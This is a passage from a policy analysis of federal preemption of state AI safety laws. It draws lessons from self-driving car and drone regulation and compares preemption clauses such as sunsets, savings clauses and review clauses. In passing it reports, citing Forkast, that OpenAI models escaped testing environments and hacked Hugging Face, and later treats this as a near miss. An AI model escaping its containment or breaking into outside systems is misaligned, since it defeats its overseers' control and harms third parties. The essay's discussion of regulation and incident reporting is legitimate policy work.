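The opposite argument has supporters in both parties. On June 16, 2026, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption from the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence* reminds Republicans that they have long defended the states as laboratories of democracy. Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that many legislatures working independently and in parallel will find more ideas than one regulator would. He and the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, want Congress to set a floor for existential and national security risks and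 let states go further.

This case depends on Congress being slow, and on states being good at both trying out rules and correcting them.

Congress has been slow to regulate. Two years after the first self-driving bills, Roll Call's *Washington goes slow on self-driving cars and states don't mind* (2019) called states "the primary forces shaping policy", and they still are. Even the FAA, an active regulator, took almost ten years to propose one drone procedure that Congress had ordered.

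Congress has sometimes been much faster at removing state rules. In 2016, Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in force for less than a month when President Obama signed a bill that replaced it with what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker standard. The 2003 federal spam law overrode California's consent rule before it took effect. The 99–1 vote in 2025 shows that preemption is not always quick, but it is safer to predict that Congress will stall on new federal duties than on preemption.

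States have corrected some of their own rules. Nevada rewrote its first self-driving car law within six years, and Colorado abandoned its AI law without ever applying it. How quickly a state acts seems to depend on whether an agency or the legislature holds the power. California's motor vehicle department acted against Cruise within weeks, while Texas's legislature took eight years to add a permit requirement for self-driving cars. Drone ordinances have the worst record of correction, because many towns kept rules like the ones Newton lost in court and nobody has sued.

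The claim about experiments is the weakest part of the argument. A state's experiment is useful to others only if someone measures the result, and Arizona did not require the reports that would have shown how Uber's tests were going. States' choices also depend heavily on which party is in power, not only on what has worked elsewhere. The legislatures writing frontier AI laws have hardly worked independently, although Illinois tried something new by adding audits.

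Drones also show why a federal floor is sometimes not enough. Newton's ordinance was stricter than federal law, so a floor would have allowed it, and a few dozen towns with similar rules could have closed a region to drone delivery. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* extends this objection to AI, arguing that the ideal of states as policy laboratories fails when one or two large states impose their standard on the whole country. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* replies that the big AI companies already comply with European rules far heavier than any state's. That answers the worry about cost, at least for large companies, but not Thierer's other complaint, that people in other states have no vote in Sacramento.

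The history of lending rules before the 2008 financial crisis favors the states more clearly than the history of drones or cars does. State regulators tried to stop abusive lending, but federal bank regulators overrode many of their rules for national banks without replacing them with equally strict ones. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* (2025) uses this example in its reply to Richard Pierce, a law professor who had urged the Trump administration to preempt state rules on AI and self-driving cars.

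### The case that weak state laws become a national ceiling

A third argument is more pessimistic about the states as well as Congress. It describes a sequence:

1. Companies soften the first state law.
2. Other states copy that law.
3. Congress copies the states.
4. Congress forbids states to go further.

Different writers make different parts of this argument. Route Fifty's *How preemption worsens the AI accountability gap* (2026), an article in a publication for state and local officials, addresses the last step, warning that a weak federal standard could become "a compliance shield that vendors can cite". The Center for American Progress fears that preemption will entrench the industry's power. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presents the middle steps as a deliberate plan. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he urges states to pass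 laws "that mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard, which he says Congress should then adopt. He calls this "reverse federalism" and warns against "policy creep" beyond the common core.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*, which summarizes a Politico report, OpenAI has lobbied state by state for similar laws. That does not prove the strategy is working. Advocacy groups, not companies, started SB 53, and officials also wanted it copied elsewhere. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that the state could offer a "blueprint" beyond its borders.

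There is good evidence for the first two steps. Companies got duties removed from SB 53, and other states reused what was left. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks. But the set of duties that companies accept has grown. By July 2026, Lehane's list included independent audits, which the industry had kept out of SB 53 a year earlier. Forkast reports that OpenAI later backed further mandates in California, after its models had escaped from testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

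Congress never copied the states' self-driving laws, so they don't support the third step. The frontier AI bills support it in part, since they have so far borrowed the states' structure without always matching their strictness. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June 2026 draft closely followed the three state laws. Those laws set different deadlines for reporting an incident, and the draft adopted California's, the longest. But the draft also required licensed assessors to judge every six months whether a large developer's safeguards were adequate, which no state requires. The FRONTIER Act, the version that reached the House, went beyond the states on most duties.

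Fu and Phillips-Robins give earlier examples of state action leading to both strong and weak federal rules. Carmakers first treated California's emission limits of the 1960s as a local oddity, and asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. The federal law that followed let California keep setting stricter limits. In the late 1980s, food companies asked Congress to override state labeling bills, and got tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. Vermont's food law, by contrast, led to a weak federal one.

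OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, comes closest to the full sequence. It builds on what OpenAI calls the emerging consensus in state law. Under the passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, federal experts would test the most capable models and recommend changes but could not block a release, and federal law would preempt "state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." If Congress enacted this, states could not add a power to block releases.

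The strongest support for the argument is that a federal ceiling can be weakened after it takes effect. A new administration weakened NHTSA's 2016 policy on self-driving cars within a year, but states could fill the gaps because the policy preempted nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a future Commerce Department could loosen the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and states could not fill the gaps.

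In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) acknowledges that premature regulation can lead to "regulatory lock-in" and counts this as a reason to preempt early. But if early rules tend to persist, a federal one will probably be harder to undo than a state one. A mistaken state law binds one state, whose legislature can repeal it by majority vote, as Colorado's did. Correcting a mistaken federal ceiling takes 60 votes in the Senate.

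### Where AI differs from cars and drones

A robotaxi in Phoenix is subject to Arizona's rules and affects people in Arizona, while an AI model is trained once and used everywhere. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), criticizes state proposals for affecting developers far beyond the state's borders. This difference strengthens the case for preemption where a state would ban a release or dictate a model's design, because the decision would affect the whole country. It also weakens the argument that states can serve as policy laboratories. Nobody can compare the safety of a model audited in Illinois with that of one in Texas, because both states have the same model. Schneier's "locality", which he counts among the states' main strengths, applies to how schools or police use AI and hardly at all to how companies train it.

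The same difference matters much less for disclosure rules. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes a transportation analyst asking of carmakers facing 50 different requirements, "How would you build a car?" An AI company can post one framework that meets the strictest state's rules without building a second model. Even for cars, the contrast is a matter of degree, since Cruise and Waymo both paused service in other states after California acted.

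The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would give the federal government the main role in national security and cybersecurity. Fu and Phillips-Robins would start by separating AI development from deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this boundary is blurry in practice, because a state rule for public chatbots may force a company to change how it trains the model behind them.

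Drones and cars also had expert federal agencies with binding authority over them. The FAA licenses drone pilots, and *Embodied AI* (2025) notes that its rules require drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude. NHTSA could recall Cruise's cars even though it had no standard for automated driving. The nearest equivalent for frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models and writes guidelines but cannot order a company to do anything. Early preemption is therefore riskier for AI than it was for cars. If the 2017 House bill had become law, car companies would still have faced recalls, but a ban on state AI laws with no new federal rules would leave frontier developers with no safety regulator.

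The lack of a federal agency for frontier AI does not prove that states can regulate it. Nevada's motor vehicle department had to learn about self-driving from Google, and few states employ people who can test whether a model could help make a biological weapon. OpenAI (2025), writing to California's governor, argued that states cannot match federal bodies on tests that need classified information. The company had an interest in saying so, but Fu and Phillips-Robins also expect federal agencies to find it much easier to recruit technical experts. They also warn supporters of preemption that a single strong regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say the nuclear power and drug regulators have. In the pessimists' view, a new office that depends on the companies for its expertise would be in much the same position as Nevada's department in 2011.

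The first self-driving laws also differed from the state AI laws in that they mostly gave permission. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also surveys American law, describes the AI laws as centered on transparency. None of the three AI laws in force or about to take effect can keep a model off the market, so they have caused nothing like the delay that Frazier and Thierer attribute to state rules on cars. The "invisible graveyard" is therefore a weak objection to these laws, though it could apply to a law like SB 1047.

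This difference also makes the car record less reassuring to people who believe states can correct their errors, and it is where the pessimists' argument gains the most. The changes that passed easily in Nevada were ones that companies wanted, but strengthening a weak disclosure law means going against the wishes of the companies it covers. Carmakers needed each new state to act, while AI developers with a tolerable law in three states mainly need the others to do nothing more.

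Finally, crashes are common enough for regulators to compare companies within a few years. Catastrophes on the scale that the state AI laws address should be far rarer, so whether a state has had one, even over decades, would be weak evidence of how good its law is.

Frazier and Thierer's principle that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance" is hard to apply to catastrophic risks, because the decisive result would be the disaster itself. The argument that states can serve as laboratories is also weaker here, since states cannot learn which law prevents catastrophes by counting them. The best available substitute is evidence from near misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Reporting rules are therefore more important than they look, which strengthens the complaint that none of the three states requires a report of stolen model weights until somebody is hurt.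 A weak standard like this could survive for years because nothing visible goes wrong, which again supports the pessimists.

### How a federal law could divide the authority

Each of the three arguments supports a different kind of clause in a federal bill. The table lists five options and what would happen under each if Congress passed it and then did nothing for ten years, roughly as it did with self-driving cars.

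| Clause | Where it has appeared | If Congress does nothing more | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | June 2026 draft: preemption ends after three years | States regain their power | Companies may only have to wait out or extend the federal rules |
| Review clause | FRONTIER Act: yearly review of framework rules | The ceiling stays | A review can loosen rules as well as tighten them |
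| Savings clause for stronger state laws | California's exemption for car emissions; Trahan's November 2026 proposal | States can keep adding duties | Someone must decide what counts as stronger |
| Deference to an equivalent federal rule | California, New York and Illinois AI laws | State law still applies | Each state judges equivalence for itself |
| Bar on state law only once a federal rule is in force | 1966 vehicle safety act | State law still applies | A weak federal rule can displace a strong state one |

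A sunset on preemption matters mostly because it means the companies, rather than people who want stronger state laws, need a new act of Congress to get their way. Had the 2017 House bill become law that year with a three-year limit, states would have regained their power at the end of 2020, a couple of months after Waymo opened its Phoenix service to everyone. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long for AI and suggests two, observing in late 2025 that ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier. A sunset works only if state laws are suspended and revive automatically, because legislatures that had to pass them again would face the same lobbying from the beginning.

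Review clauses look similar but do much less. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would direct the Commerce Department to review its rules for safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as it sees fit. That would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it would not give states any power back if the department did nothing. The FAA's long delays show that an agency can miss a deadline set by statute.

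A savings clause for stronger state laws protects most directly against a weak federal ceiling, but it also reduces uniformity the most. The car emissions exemption limits that loss by holding carmakers to two sets of rules. Congress could do the same for AI by letting states copy a single stricter set of duties, perhaps Illinois's. But the federal government can withdraw such an exemption, as it did when it canceled California's waivers. Congress would also need to word a savings clause carefully, since the one in the 1966 act did not protect the airbag lawsuit in *Geier*.

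The FRONTIER Act also has a savings clause, but a less-noticed provision would make its licensed assessors immune from state lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue them only in federal court, for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

Deference clauses are the only option in the table that states can adopt without Congress, and all three have done so for incident reporting. They reduce duplicate paperwork and let each state refuse a federal rule it considers too weak, but they don't help a company that objects to the state's rule itself. *Advisory Nonpreemption*, a law review article by Light that uses self-driving cars as an example, proposes a related method in which federal agencies could make clear early on that they are leaving room for the states for now. The FAA's 2016 statement about local drone rules had roughly this effect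 in the Newton and Texas cases. This method can't be used for frontier AI until a federal agency has authority it could give up.

The 1966 clause for cars, which has the longest record, ties preemption to existing federal standards and so avoids the gap in safety rules that senators feared in 2018. Bullock recommends matching the scope of preemption to the federal rule for AI as well. A federal whistleblower rule should displace state whistleblower rules, and a federal transparency rule state transparency rules, but neither should affect state laws on self-driving cars.

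Supporters of early preemption object that state rules would accumulate in the meantime. For disclosure laws, waiting would do little harm, since companies can comply with every state's law by satisfying the strictest. The more serious drawback is that an agency under industry pressure could quickly issue a weak rule to preempt state laws. A trigger combined with a sunset would limit the damage, because states would recover their power if the federal rule proved inadequate and Congress failed to renew it.

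These options could also apply differently to different duties. The case for a federal ceiling is stronger for release bans than for reporting rules, because one state's release ban affects users everywhere, while an extra report is a modest burden on one company. The FRONTIER Act does almost the opposite, expressly overriding state reporting rules but not state release bans.
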